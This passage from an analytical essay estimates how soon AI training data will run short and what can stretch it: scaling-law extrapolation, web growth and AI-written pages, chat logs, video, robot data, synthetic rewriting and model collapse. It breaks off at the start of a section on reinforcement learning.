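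The estimate of how long bigger models can substitute for data depends most on the exponents. Moving α and β by one standard error each changes the factor of 56 to between 41 and 81, or 2.3 to 2.7 years. Other sets of training runs give a much wider range. Videau and colleagues fitted the Chinchilla formula and their own version of it to two large sets of runs, once using the full set and once using a selection that took less compute. Putting their exponents into the expression gives factors from about 6 to about 150, or 1.1 to 3.1 years. (The power k in their formula drops out, because it transforms both developers' losses in the same way.) On the runs they trained themselves, their formula gave the lowest factor and the Chinchilla formula gave 54, so the choice of formula can matter as much as the choice of data.

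### How far the formula can be trusted

The replication's constants come from runs of at most 1.3 × 10²² operations. A run at the limit would use three million times as many operations as the largest of these, with about 900 times as many tokens and 1,300 times as many parameters.

Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, measured how unreliable even a much shorter extrapolation can be. They fitted the Chinchilla formula by the standard method to four published sets of training runs, including the replication's. They then searched for other constants that matched the same runs at least as well, and compared the predictions at 300 times the largest compute in each set. The predictions of the compute needed for a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146. If compute grows fivefold a year, that is a difference of 1.6 to 3.1 years, about as long as the whole period being estimated.

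Part of the disagreement arises because the standard method does not find the best constants. Its fitting error was 2% to 180% above the minimum. But a good search does not remove the disagreement. On artificial data, two fits within 1% of the minimum still differed by a factor of 75.

The irreducible loss E is another weak point. It is the same for both developers, so it cancels when their losses are compared, but its standard error of 0.03 is larger than the entire excess loss at the limit, 0.022. Besiroglu and colleagues also recovered the original losses only to within about 0.01, which is roughly the difference between the excess loss at the limit and the lowest excess loss that fixed data allow.

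Videau and colleagues fitted the same formula to nearly the same runs and found E = 1.91. If they are right, loss cannot reach the total of 1.839 that the calculation predicts at the limit, because that is below the floor. They explain that no measured run comes close to where loss levels off, so the data cannot distinguish a constant floor from a penalty that shrinks slowly. In one set of runs, E fell from 0.45 to 0.03 when they switched from the Chinchilla formula to their own. The estimate of "about half a year" therefore means only that the delay is probably short, and the date at which the delay becomes unbounded is much less certain than the decimals suggest.

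The direction of the result is more certain. Under any formula in which a bigger model can partly make up for missing data, the delay starts at zero and grows gradually. If the data penalty for a fixed dataset never disappears, the delay eventually becomes unbounded.

### From a delay in loss to a delay in general AI

The formula also shows the relative size of the contested gain. If OpenAI had spent all of GPT-6 Astra's estimated compute on compute-optimal text prediction, the excess loss would be about 0.042. From there, it would fall by 0.020 before the text ran out and by another 0.011 before fixed data became an absolute barrier. A scaling law is not enough to determine whether the last 0.011 separates a very capable system from general AI.

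Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers loss a good candidate for one of several measures of AI progress. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, agrees that loss can predict how strong a model will be after training on text. But reinforcement learning can then add capability while the loss stays the same, as with GPT-4o and o1.

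In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download. Among models with the same loss before reinforcement learning, scores on Epoch AI's capability index rose an estimated 52% as fast as the best score among all the models studied, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. The result was about the same whether the loss was measured on code, web text or a mixture.

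Suppose the same rate applied to a developer whose loss stopped falling completely at the limit. This developer would take 2/0.52 ≈ 3.8 years to reach the capability that the unlimited path reached in two years, a delay of 1.8 years. The interval gives delays from 0.7 to 3.7 years. The delay would be longer for higher levels of capability but would remain finite, whereas the calculation based on loss alone makes it infinite.

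This case is pessimistic because bigger models would keep lowering the loss for some time after the limit is reached. But it could also be too optimistic. Ivanov thinks the trend may not carry over to the leading closed models, especially if training after the text-prediction stage became the only way to improve them.

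## Data gathered from the web, product use, cameras and robots

The estimates in years assumed an endless supply of text as good as human text. Real sources differ greatly in how much data they can provide, who may use it and how much a model learns from it.

### The web

Web text grows much more slowly than the demand for it. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that it grows only 3% a year. Applied to the roughly 100 trillion tokens of distinct good text, that rate adds 3 trillion tokens a year, about a twelfth of what Alibaba used for Qwen3. Five years at that rate would add 16% to the stock. With demand rising 2.2-fold a year, that would postpone the shortage by a little over two months.

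Much of the new text on the web is at least partly machine-written. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, ran 490,000 English-language pages from Common Crawl through a program that detects AI writing. In a random sample of 10,000 pages from July 2026, 10% showed significant signs of it. The share was over a third among pages published since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Rates varied by type of site, from about 9% on .com addresses in early 2026 to about 1% on .edu and .gov addresses.

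False alarms explain little of this, because the program flagged only about 1% of .com pages from 2021, when AI-written pages were rare. But the count probably includes some human writing that someone polished with a chatbot, because Pew Research Center, where the team works, counted every page that the program scored at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully AI).

The two shares also give a rough check on the growth rate. If a tenth of all pages and over a third of the newer ones show signs of AI, newer pages make up less than 30% of the sample. If they make up nearly 30% after less than four years, that would suggest growth faster than 3% a year, unless many of them replaced older pages that have disappeared.

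Site owners can also keep crawlers out. They can list off-limits pages in a file called robots.txt, although obeying it is voluntary, or set their servers to refuse crawlers' requests or require a login. Archives keep the copies they already have, so blocking mainly reduces the supply of new writing. It probably also lowers the average quality of what remains, since newspapers have more reason to block crawlers than spam sites do. Because q measures other sources against the good part of the web, the web's limit is volume rather than usefulness.

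### Chat logs and records of work

Product use could supply far more text than the web adds each year. If a billion people each typed 100 words a day to chatbots, they would produce about 46 trillion tokens a year, equal to nearly half the distinct good text on the indexed web. However, that total would be split among several companies, and much of it would be similar short requests. The chatbots' replies would add more tokens, but that text would be model-written.

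The most useful part of a log may be what the user does after the model replies, because a corrected answer or a rewritten paragraph shows what the model got wrong. Transcripts of AI agents also record each command and its result, including error messages and failed tests. These transcripts partly supply the step-by-step records of work that Reed found missing from the web. But they cover the tasks that people already trust agents with, so they can narrow a model's experience, as in Jiang and colleagues' Amazon example.

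In *A Stargate for Data*, the AI researcher Will Depue (2026) expects consumer products to become a massive source of training data, because a better product attracts more users, who generate more data. He also wants AI companies to persuade important firms to stop deleting their records, even before anyone has agreed to buy those records.

A reader of Depue's essay objected that large firms will accept only zero-data-retention contracts, which forbid the AI company from keeping the data that firms send. As their data become scarcer and more valuable, firms have more reason to insist on these terms, and the reader expects many to switch suppliers at any hint that an AI company is working around the terms. The reader suggests instead a model that learns on the job inside the customer's own systems and sends nothing back to its developer. Such a model could become very good at one firm's accounting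 without adding to a common training set.

Recordings of work on screen raise the same problem. For all these records, permission seems a tighter limit than volume or usefulness.

### How much video there is

To compare video with text, Villalobos and colleagues count one second of video as about 30 tokens. A million hours is then

10⁶ hours × 3,600 seconds × 30 tokens ≈ 1.1 × 10¹¹ tokens

or only about 0.1 trillion. Matching the 300 trillion usable tokens of human text would take about 2.8 billion hours. The world has more than that, since their estimate of 1,350 trillion tokens for all video corresponds to 12.5 billion hours.

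The 30-token figure is a convention, and real systems use other rates. Hwang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Mid-Training Language Models on Raw Video*, trained a model on 7 million YouTube clips, taking 16 frames from each at five-second intervals. This produced 64.4 billion tokens, or 576 per frame and 115 per second of video. At that rate, the world's video would amount to about 5,200 trillion tokens. Sampling the same video at one frame a second would raise the total to nearly 26,000 trillion.

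Public video can also disappear. The collection that Hwang and colleagues used lists about 20 million YouTube videos, of which 17 million were still online.

### LeCun's four-year-old

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, argues that a child's eyes take in more data than a language model does. In the version quoted in *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun*, a model trains on about 2 × 10¹³ bytes of text, which would take a person 170,000 years to read at eight hours a day. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun assumes that the optic nerve carries 20 megabytes a second:

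16,000 × 3,600 × 2 × 10⁷ ≈ 10¹⁵ bytes

That is about 50 times the text. A more recent version of the comparison, in The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, puts all the text on the internet and the child's visual input at about 10¹⁴ bytes each.

One reply is that 20 megabytes a second is far too high. Other estimates for the optic nerve run from about 1 to 10 megabits a second, which would give the child between 7 × 10¹² and 7 × 10¹³ bytes. At the high end, the child would have less than four times as much data as the model in the interview, and at the low end the child would have less data than the model.

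Another reply is that blind children also learn to speak and reason. LeCun answers that these children get their data through touch, according to IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI*. Critics add that leading models now train on images as well as text, so a fair comparison would include the images.

The number of bytes is also a poor measure of how much there is to learn, since one frame of a video is usually almost identical to the next. LeCun accepts that video is redundant but argues that children still learn about gravity and how objects behave from what they see, without any labels. He is building models that learn from video by predicting only the broad structure of a scene and ignoring unpredictable detail. If he is right that this takes a different kind of model, more video will do little to improve current language models.

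### Can images and video replace text?

*Beyond Language Modeling* (Tong, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compares a model trained on 520 billion tokens of text with one trained on the same text plus 520 billion tokens of visual data, mainly raw video. The second model predicted ordinary web text very slightly better and an unfamiliar collection of notes slightly worse, so doubling the number of training tokens with video did almost nothing for text prediction. A mixture of text and captioned images did worse than text with video, which Tong and colleagues attribute to the unusual wording of captions.

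Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, fitted scaling laws to mixtures of plain text and image-text data, which consist of pictures with the writing around them. They calculated how much more compute a mixed run needs to match a text-only run's loss on plain text. Their results also give an estimate of q. If the text-only run uses one unit of compute, and the mixed run spends T on plain text and V on image-text data, then

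T + qV = 1

| Image-text tokens per plain-text token | T | V | Extra compute in total | Implied q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.952 | 0.095 | 4.7% | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.915 | 0.183 | 9.8% | 0.46 |
| 0.3 | 0.899 | 0.270 | 16.9% | 0.37 |

The last column is a calculation from their published figures. It suggests that small amounts of image-text data are worth roughly half as much as plain text, and less as their share grows.

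The pictures themselves may contribute none of this value. In the follow-up *More Than Seeing*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of models on identical text, but replaced every image with blank padding for one model in each pair. Across six model sizes, with up to 3 billion active parameters, the loss on plain text differed by 0.006% on average. So the text around the pictures was probably what helped the models predict plain text in the earlier experiment, and a web crawler could have collected that text anyway.

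The images did help with spatial reasoning. On spatial problems described only in words, the largest model scored 44.3% with images and 39.9% without. The gains were most consistent for keeping track of where objects are, following routes and planning moves. In Blocksworld, a puzzle about stacking blocks in a given order, the model solved 27.6% of problems with images and 21.0% without. Images raised the overall spatial score at five of the six model sizes, but the gain did not grow steadily with size and was only about 1.2 points at two of the larger sizes. Average scores on general language tests hardly changed.

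Images and raw video have a q close to zero when q is measured by the loss on text. They still add coverage, because they teach some spatial skills better than the text did.

Even that contribution can end early. Hwang and colleagues took a trained language model with 1.7 billion parameters and trained it further on videos without captions, to predict the next piece of each video. They then trained both this model and an unmodified copy, in the same way, to answer questions about images. The model that had seen video scored 5.1 points higher on image tests, 2.9 on video tests and 0.9 on text tests. The text gain was partly because it lost less ability during the image training, which cut the unmodified copy's score on school mathematics by 23.5 points and the video-trained model's by 18.6.

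Nearly all the improvement in image and video scores came in the first 30% of the video training, about 46,000 hours. The remaining 109,000 hours changed the scores by less than half a point, though a larger model or another method might have learned more from those hours.

Models trained from scratch to generate images may need much more visual data as they grow. Tong and colleagues found that the best number of training tokens grows as C^0.53 for language and C^0.63 for vision, where C is training compute. By their calculation, the need for visual data grows 51-fold relative to the need for text when a model goes from 1 billion to 1 trillion parameters. The world's video, at 30 tokens a second, is only 4.5 times the usable text, so a model that needed equal amounts of both at 1 billion parameters could run short of video first as it grew. *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (2025)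 similarly reports that longer training helps more than a bigger model when image tokens dominate the data. Activating only some of a network's parameters for each token halves the difference between the language and vision exponents.

These models are all small by the standards of leading developers. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) covers somewhat larger models, with up to 13.5 billion parameters, and finds that learning to generate images adds very little to a model's understanding. It does not test video, and it leaves open whether a model with over a trillion parameters could use the same training to build an internal simulator of the world. For now, video's contribution to training is limited much more by how useful it is to models than by how much of it exists.

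### Robot data

There is no web-sized store of training data for robots, because few people have recorded the exact movements of their hands. Robot data has usually come from teleoperation, in which a person steers a robot through a task. Xiaomi's report on its model, *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), describes this as slow, costly and dependent on the available hardware. OpenDriveLab's *Introducing AgiBot World Colosseo* (2025) presents one of the larger collections of robot data, with over a million recorded attempts at 217 tasks and human checks on quality.

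Companies now collect much more data without robots. Xiaomi gathered over 100,000 hours from people using handheld grippers fitted with sensors. A vision-language model then labelled the whole collection in about two weeks by describing what happened in each segment. Generalist AI, the start-up that published *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, had 270,000 hours in November 2025 and was adding more than 10,000 a week. By the time of its next model, GEN-1, it had half a million. *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* explains that people wear pincers that record what they see and how they move while they work.

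Half a million hours of data is only about 0.05 trillion tokens at 30 tokens a second. The labelling is automatic, but every hour of data takes an hour of someone's work. Collecting 10,000 hours a week takes 250 people working 40 hours each, so the supply grows with the workforce, not computing power.

Up to the largest amounts tested, more data has kept improving robots. *GE-Act 2.0* (2026) reports success rates on unfamiliar tasks for two robots:

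| Hours of training data | First robot | Second robot |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 17.1% | 13.4% |
| 1,200 | 22.6% | 21.0% |
| 5,000 | 27.3% | 23.5% |
| 30,000 | 44.1% | 31.1% |

A hundred times more data multiplied the success rates by about 2.5. Some skills did not improve, and neither robot closed a zip in any of 240 attempts.

Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *EgoScale*, fitted a scaling law to video from cameras that people wore on their heads. Software estimated the hand movements in 20,854 hours of it, and the model learned to predict them. Its error on new videos followed

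L = 0.024 − 0.003 × ln D

The published version of the formula states D in hours, but that would make the error negative above about 3,000 hours. The formula works if D is in thousands of hours. The error then falls from 0.024 at 1,000 hours to 0.015 at 20,000. Over the same range, the average score on five robot tasks, with partial credit for unfinished ones, rose from 0.30 to 0.71. Each doubling of the data lowers the error by about 0.002. At that rate, the error would reach zero at around 3 million hours, so the improvement must slow before then.

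Generalist AI instead fits a power law, L = (D_c/D)^α, where D_c and α are constants for each task, so the error L approaches zero but never reaches it as the amount of data D grows. Repeating data also seems to affect robot models much as it affects language models, since *Mind to Hand* (2025) finds that Muennighoff and colleagues' formula predicts a robot model's losses well.

The companies disagree about whether data is still the main limit. Generalist AI says robotics is "no longer limited by data", while *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* calls data volume the primary bottleneck. They may disagree because they trained on different amounts of data. Xiaomi tested scaling on up to 20,000 hours, where more data helped more than a bigger model. On Generalist AI's much larger collection, a 1-billion-parameter model stopped improving while a 7-billion-parameter model continued to improve.

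Adding the wrong kind of data can make a robot perform worse. *UniWAM* (2026) found that mixing first-person video of people into a small robot dataset reduced performance, although it may help with larger datasets. *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (2025) reports that the developers of the OpenVLA model got better results after removing DROID, a large robot dataset, from the training data. Generalist AI also found that data quality and diversity mattered more than volume.

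Robots may come to need less data for each new task. Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reports that its model can learn a task from a single demonstration, an ability that seems to come from training on large amounts of physical data. What is scarce, therefore, is mostly varied, good recordings. This shortage matters a great deal for automating physical work, but much less for general AI defined by cognitive work.

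### Depue's "Stargate for Data"

Depue proposes a data-collection project on the scale of Stargate, OpenAI's huge data centre construction programme. He estimates that AI developers pay outside suppliers about $7 billion a year for data, not counting what they spend collecting data themselves, and expects the total to exceed $100 billion a year by 2030. To reach that level, spending would have to nearly double every year from 2026.

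He bases his forecast mainly on an analogy with compute. He considers data just as important, so he expects developers to spend a significant fraction of their compute budgets on it as free data run out. Suppliers are growing fast, and he mentions a rumour that Mercor, a three-year-old company that hires experts to produce training data, has revenue of $2 billion. These points don't establish the $100 billion figure, and he leaves the detailed plan to a later essay.

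Some of the money would buy more of what developers already use, such as hard mathematics problems, code and legal drafts. The rest would pay for unpublished knowledge, including undocumented procedures and what experienced workers know but have never written down. He would start with a census of existing data, then predict what a model in 2030 will still do badly and use that to decide what to collect now. Developers could get the data by licensing private archives, buying whole companies or even running businesses at a loss for the records they produce. He also suggests laws covering data from publicly funded research.

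Depue thinks current methods could automate most of the economy if the data covered it. He expects that models would be as good at accounting as they are at programming if developers had equally good data for both. He concludes that the pace of automation will be "directly rate-limited by our ability to collect data about it". Data on rare cases become more valuable as models improve, because covering the last 1% of a job may be what lets a company automate all of it.

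The obvious objection is that better learning algorithms might need less data. One reader pointed out that a fruit fly learns to avoid a smell after a single shock, so the need for huge datasets may be a flaw of current networks. Depue had already argued that such breakthroughs are slow and unpredictable, and that no algorithm can learn from information that nobody has recorded. The second argument is strong for a firm's private procedures, but weaker for skills that a model could learn by practising.

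A budget of $100 billion would add little to the volume of training data, because paying people to write is so expensive. It could do much more to widen the range of work the data covers. At $100 an hour, it would pay for a billion hours of expert work, or a million hours in each of 1,000 occupations. That is more than the 300 years of experience per occupation in Forethought's estimate, but the supply would be very expensive and far from automatic.

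## Text that models write for training

Synthetic text takes very little compute to produce. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) calculates that a model with N parameters uses about 4N operations per token to read a document and write a new version of equal length. At that rate, a model with 1.7 billion parameters could rewrite all 100 trillion tokens of distinct good text with about 7 × 10²³ operations, less than a thousandth of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. Because volume is not an obstacle, the value of synthetic text depends on how much a model can still learn from it.

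### How models produce training text

In rephrasing, a program gives a human-written document to a small model with an instruction, such as to turn it into a list of questions and answers. Simple filters remove failed outputs, and the developer mixes the rest with original text for training. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 486-billion-token dataset that a 1.7-billion-parameter model produced by rephrasing web pages as mathematics problems, tables, tutorials and lists of frequently asked questions.

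A developer can also give a model only a seed, such as a topic, and ask it to write a new document. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) took topics from web pages and had a 7-billion-parameter model write textbooks on them, with chapters for different audiences and often with exercises. *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models* (Qin, Dong and colleagues, 2025) generated mathematics questions. A classifier picked out web pages about mathematics, and a program extracted their concepts and randomly combined concepts from different pages. A model wrote questions about the combinations, and another model call produced the answers. Because the concepts can combine in so many ways, this method can produce far more questions than the pages contain.

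In distillation, a smaller model (the student) trains on the outputs of a stronger one (the teacher). The outputs can be ordinary text. If the developer also has the teacher's probabilities, the student can learn to match them by minimising, at each position,

−Σ p(v) ln s(v)

where p(v) and s(v) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to token v, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. After "The kettle began to", a text sample contains only one continuation, perhaps "whistle". The probabilities also tell the student how plausible "boil" would have been, so each token teaches it more.

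Distillation helps a developer catch up with a stronger model, but the developer of the strongest model has no better teacher, except an ensemble of its own models. Distillation also makes the evidence on rephrasing harder to interpret, because in most studies the model that rewrites the text was trained on far more data than the student and may add some of its own knowledge.

### The limit on new information

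Let W stand for the facts about the world, T for a model's training text and S for the text it then generates. The model learns about W only through T, so a theorem called the data-processing inequality applies:

I(W; S) ≤ I(W; T)

Mutual information, written I, is how much one thing reveals about another. If a model's training text gives no clue to a bridge's height, the model can write a million pages that mention the height, but every height it gives will be a guess.

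Outside sources can add information to the text a model writes for training. The model could look up facts in a database, or a checker could reject wrong answers. A checker that accepts one sample in eight adds at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information per accepted sample. Programs that score a model's attempts at a task add information in the same way.

The inequality doesn't account for how hard the information is to extract. By its measure, a proof holds nothing beyond its axioms, yet a student learns a great deal from reading one. A language model also often fails to learn a fact well from a single wording. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (Yu and Xiong, 2026) gives the example of a page saying that the Delphi method, a forecasting technique, came out of American military work in the 1950s and 1960s. The rewritten version is a question about where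 the method originated, followed by the answer. It contains no new fact, but it trains the model to recall the old one from a different cue.

*Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* cites an experiment in which a model learned more from a set of articles by training on its own rephrasings of them. Training Llama 3.1 8B repeatedly on the articles, which totaled 1.3 million tokens, raised its accuracy on questions about them by at most 3.5%. Training it on 840 million tokens of its own rephrasings raised its accuracy by 16.6%.

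Roberts and colleagues ran a stricter test by training the rewriting model from scratch. It had as many parameters as the student and trained on the same 5 billion tokens of web text. It learned to follow rewriting instructions from 1,000 documents that a stronger model had rewritten, too few to pass on much outside knowledge. At every size from 550 million to 3 billion parameters, a student trained on both original and rewritten text reached a lower loss than the best student trained on the original text alone. As the compute budget grew from the equivalent of 3 passes to 24, the best share of rewritten text for the largest student rose from 13% to 71%.

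### Model collapse

If each model trains only on the previous model's output, errors can accumulate. The simplest example replaces the language model with a normal distribution. Draw n samples from it, fit a new normal distribution to them, draw n samples from the new one, and repeat. Each fit measures the spread of the samples around their own average, which lies closer to them than the true average does. The fitted variance is therefore slightly too small on average, and after g generations its expected value is

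σ²(1 − 1/n)^g

where σ² is the original variance. With n = 100, only 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37% of the variance is left after 100 generations. A typical run does even worse and keeps about 13%, because a few runs with unusually high variance pull up the average. Rare values disappear first, since a sample of 100 seldom includes them and the next fit then makes them rarer still. With n = 10,000, however, about 99% of the expected variance would remain.

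Shumailov and colleagues (2024) made this effect famous in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They fine-tuned successive generations of a small language model, each on text generated by the one before. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails.

In that experiment, each generation's text mostly replaced the text before it. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that developers are more likely to keep the real data and add synthetic data to it. They proved that in linear regression, the error grows with every generation if new data replace old data, but never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64) times its first-generation value if the data accumulate.

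The normal distribution behaves similarly. If every fit uses the original samples and all later ones, generation k multiplies the expected variance by 1 − 1/(nk²), instead of the 1 − 1/n that applies when new samples replace old ones. With n = 100, about 98% of the expected variance remains even after infinitely many generations. The web is more like the first case than the second, because archives keep the older human pages as AI-written pages appear.

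Kang and colleagues tested for collapse in ordinary training, though only over one generation. They found no damage from rephrased text, although earlier work by Dohmatob and colleagues had suggested that even 1% synthetic data could do harm. But models trained only on synthetic textbooks had clearly higher loss on many kinds of human writing, which is more consistent with the earlier warnings. Rephrasing ties each synthetic document to a different human one, so it probably preserves more of the original variety.

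A developer that keeps its human text can therefore avoid collapse. But a limit on the damage does not mean that synthetic text improves the model, and adding more of it may stop helping.

### Comparisons with ordinary web text

The largest reported gains come from comparisons with poor text. Kang and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models, with up to 3 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens. At larger data budgets, a mixture of one-third rephrased text and two-thirds web text reached a given loss with 5 to 10 times fewer tokens than web text alone. If the values of the two kinds of text simply add up, a fivefold saving requires

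(2/3 + q/3) × 1/5 = 1

which gives q = 13, and a tenfold saving gives q = 28. But rephrased text alone was no faster than web text alone, so in that comparison q was at most about 1. A single value of q cannot describe both results. The two kinds of text evidently complement each other, and the best share of rephrased text settled at around 30%.

These values also use the wrong baseline for this question. The baseline was unfiltered web text, whereas q compares a source with good human text. The tests mostly measured loss on curated writing, so a good filter must have been able to provide some of the benefit that came from rephrasing.

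The same problem affects *BeyondWeb* (2025), a study by DatologyAI, which sells data curation. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on the company's mixture of web and synthetic text needed only 23 billion tokens to match the benchmark scores of a model trained on 180 billion tokens of lightly filtered web text. The synthetic text may not explain all of this 7.7-fold reduction, because the web pages behind it were also better than those in the baseline.

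A smaller test in *BeyondWeb* is more informative about a shortage of human text. It trained 1-billion-parameter models on 20 billion tokens each, including the same 10 billion tokens of human text. When the other 10 billion tokens repeated that text, the average score was 45.5%. When they were new human text, or continuations of the existing documents written by a model, the score was 46.2%. Taken literally, this means q = 1 for the continuations. However, the model that wrote them had been trained on far more than 20 billion tokens, and the difference between repeated and new text was only 0.7 points.

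### The value of rewriting a fixed dataset

*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* estimates q directly, under the name "token effectiveness". Models with 14 million to 600 million parameters trained on human text and up to 16 paraphrases of each document. If r is the number of paraphrased tokens per original token, the average value of a paraphrased token is

q = (R\*/r)·(1 − e^(−r/R\*))

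This is Muennighoff and colleagues' formula for repeated text, except that R\*, which caps the total gain as a multiple of the original dataset, is not fixed. It falls as the model grows and as it gets more original text per parameter. With 20 original tokens per parameter, the fitted constants give these values:

| Model size | R\* | q at r = 1 | q at r = 4 | q at r = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 7.4 | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.41 |
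| 600 million | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.04 |

For the larger model, unlimited paraphrases help less than adding new text equal in size to the original dataset, while simply repeating the dataset could help as much as adding up to four times its size in new text. When extrapolated, the formula predicts that paraphrasing is almost useless for models with 7 billion parameters or more.

The megadocs study's results give a similarly low q for large numbers of rewrites. The study trained a 300-million-parameter model with 200 million tokens of human text and compared each method with the best result from repeated passes and tuned regularization. With 32 rephrasings per document, the model did as well as it would have with 1.48 times as much human text, and further rephrasings seemed unlikely to help much. The rephrasings contained about 18 times as many tokens as the originals, so q ≈ 0.48/18 ≈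 0.03.

Joining all rephrasings of a document into one long document increased the multiplier to 1.64. Inserting explanations of how each part of the original leads to the next increased it to 1.80, or q ≈ 0.07. These gains also showed less sign of levelling off. But Llama 3.1 8B wrote the explanations and could have added background knowledge that the original documents lacked.

Yu and Xiong report much larger gains from training the rewriting model itself. They used reinforcement learning to reward it for writing well, staying faithful to the source and producing text that the student, the model trained on the rewrites, had not yet mastered. Whenever the student stopped improving, they updated the rewriting model and added its new output to the old. The students had 400 million to 2 billion parameters and 5% to 15% of the human text they would need for compute-optimal training. Measured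 by how much new human text would have given the same performance, training with the rewrites was worth 3.4 to 8.6 times as much as repeating the human text. On average, each token the students processed, including repeats, was worth 0.7 to 1.1 new human tokens.

Those figures measure benchmark accuracy, not loss. Many of the benchmarks consist of questions, and one of the two rewriting methods turns documents into tasks such as questions and answers. The 2-billion-parameter student scored higher on average than a model trained on the same number of tokens of entirely new human text. But on HellaSwag, where models choose a plausible continuation of a text, a task closer to ordinary text prediction, the student closed only about 42% of the gap between training on repeated text and training on new text. Part of the average gain may therefore come from practice with the question format.

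When the rewriting model turned documents into tasks, training with the faithfulness reward raised the share of cases in which it stayed faithful to the source from 35% to 96%. Another model judged faithfulness, so this result weakens Javed's argument that human experts must decide which synthetic data are good, at least when there is a source document to check against. Discarding earlier synthetic text lowered the gain, which fits Gerstgrasser and colleagues' advice to accumulate data.

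### Do larger models still benefit?

Roberts and colleagues trained a model with 22 billion parameters on data that was 32% rewritten text, the share their scaling law predicted would be best. Its average loss on a varied collection of text was 0.983 bits per byte, compared with 1.061 for a model trained on human text alone with the same compute. They present this result as evidence against the forecast that paraphrasing stops helping at about 7 billion parameters.

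The individual results suggest another explanation. These are some of the losses behind the averages:

| Test text | Human text only | With 32% rewritten text |
|---|---|---|
| C4, ordinary English web pages | 0.827 | 0.828 |
| Wikipedia articles | 0.726 | 0.716 |
| Program code in 100 languages | 1.106 | 0.694 |

The human text came from educational web pages. The rewriting model had trained on much more code, so it could pass on knowledge that those pages lacked. The added knowledge improved coverage, but the result is weak evidence about whether rewriting alone still helps at that size. The human text was also plentiful, whereas the forecast concerns a fixed dataset.

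The experiment in which the rewriting model had no extra data is a better test. Its student model had 3 billion parameters and only 1.7 original tokens per parameter, for which the formula gives R\* = 3.9, so the formula also predicts a substantial benefit. Nobody has yet tested models of several hundred billion parameters under the same conditions.

Using a larger model to rewrite text does not necessarily help. Niklaus and colleagues found little benefit from going beyond 1 billion parameters, even when the model being trained had 6.2 billion. *BeyondWeb* puts the point of diminishing returns at 3 billion, and Kang and colleagues found that a 70-billion-parameter model's rewrites were no better than an 8-billion-parameter model's. Since larger models generally know more, this suggests that much of the benefit comes from changing the text's form rather than from knowledge the rewriting model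 adds. The choice of form matters a great deal. In Niklaus and colleagues' tests, rewriting text as mathematics problems or tables gave better results than a strong collection of web text, but several kinds of plain rewording gave worse results.

Qin and colleagues predict that gains from training on generated mathematics questions will begin to fade at around 300 billion tokens, about 67 times the size of their largest training set, which had 4.5 billion. Oddly, their fitted curves also put a 3-billion-parameter model ahead of an 8-billion-parameter model at 1 trillion tokens, with 83.1% against 82.6% on a mathematics test, although the larger model led by 11 points at 4.5 billion. Performance was still improving at 4.5 billion tokens, so the experiments don't establish where it levels off.

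### How long rewriting could postpone the shortage

If rewriting made the stock of human text worth m times as much, it would postpone the shortage by about 1.27 × ln m years, by the same calculation as for Kim and colleagues' gain in data efficiency. The megadocs multipliers of 1.48 to 1.80 would give about 0.5 to 0.7 years, and Yu and Xiong's multipliers of 3.4 to 5.2, which cover all but their most favourable setting, would give 1.6 to 2.1 years. These estimates are optimistic because they assume that gains measured on at most a few billion tokens persist at 100 trillion, that benchmark gains count as gains in loss, and that the extra training takes no more compute than training on new text. The total value of rewriting a fixed stock is also finite in these studies, so the shortage would still come.

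Rewriting could also make use of pages that developers now throw away. In another *BeyondWeb* test, models trained on 10 billion tokens of good web text and 10 billion from another source. They scored 45.6% on average when the other source was low-quality web text, and 48.6% when a model had first rewritten such text. Rewriting the good text instead gave 49.2%, but that adds no new source material. Since filters discard most of the web, the rejected pages may contain many facts that the good ones lack. However, the number of rejected pages is also limited, and rewriting cannot recover information they never contained.

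## Practice on tasks that a program can score

A program that checks a model's answers can provide new information about which attempts worked, whereas rewriting a text cannot add facts that the text lacked. Reinforcement learning (RL) uses these results as training data, making the behaviour that led to good scores more probable.

In a widely used version called GRPO, the model attempts each problem several times, and training compares each score with the group's average. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts at a mathematics problem are correct. If a correct attempt scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25. Training then makes the tokens of each correct attempt more probable, with a weight of 0.75, and those of each wrong attempt less probable, with a weight of 0.25. If all 16 attempts are correct or all are wrong, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem.

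In self-supervised training, a web page supplies the right answer for every token. Here, someone has to provide a task and a program that can score it, and the model gets only a score at the end of each attempt. But the model generates the attempts itself, and one problem can produce thousands of them, so a developer that has run out of human text can still use more compute to generate new training data.

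### Learning without human examples

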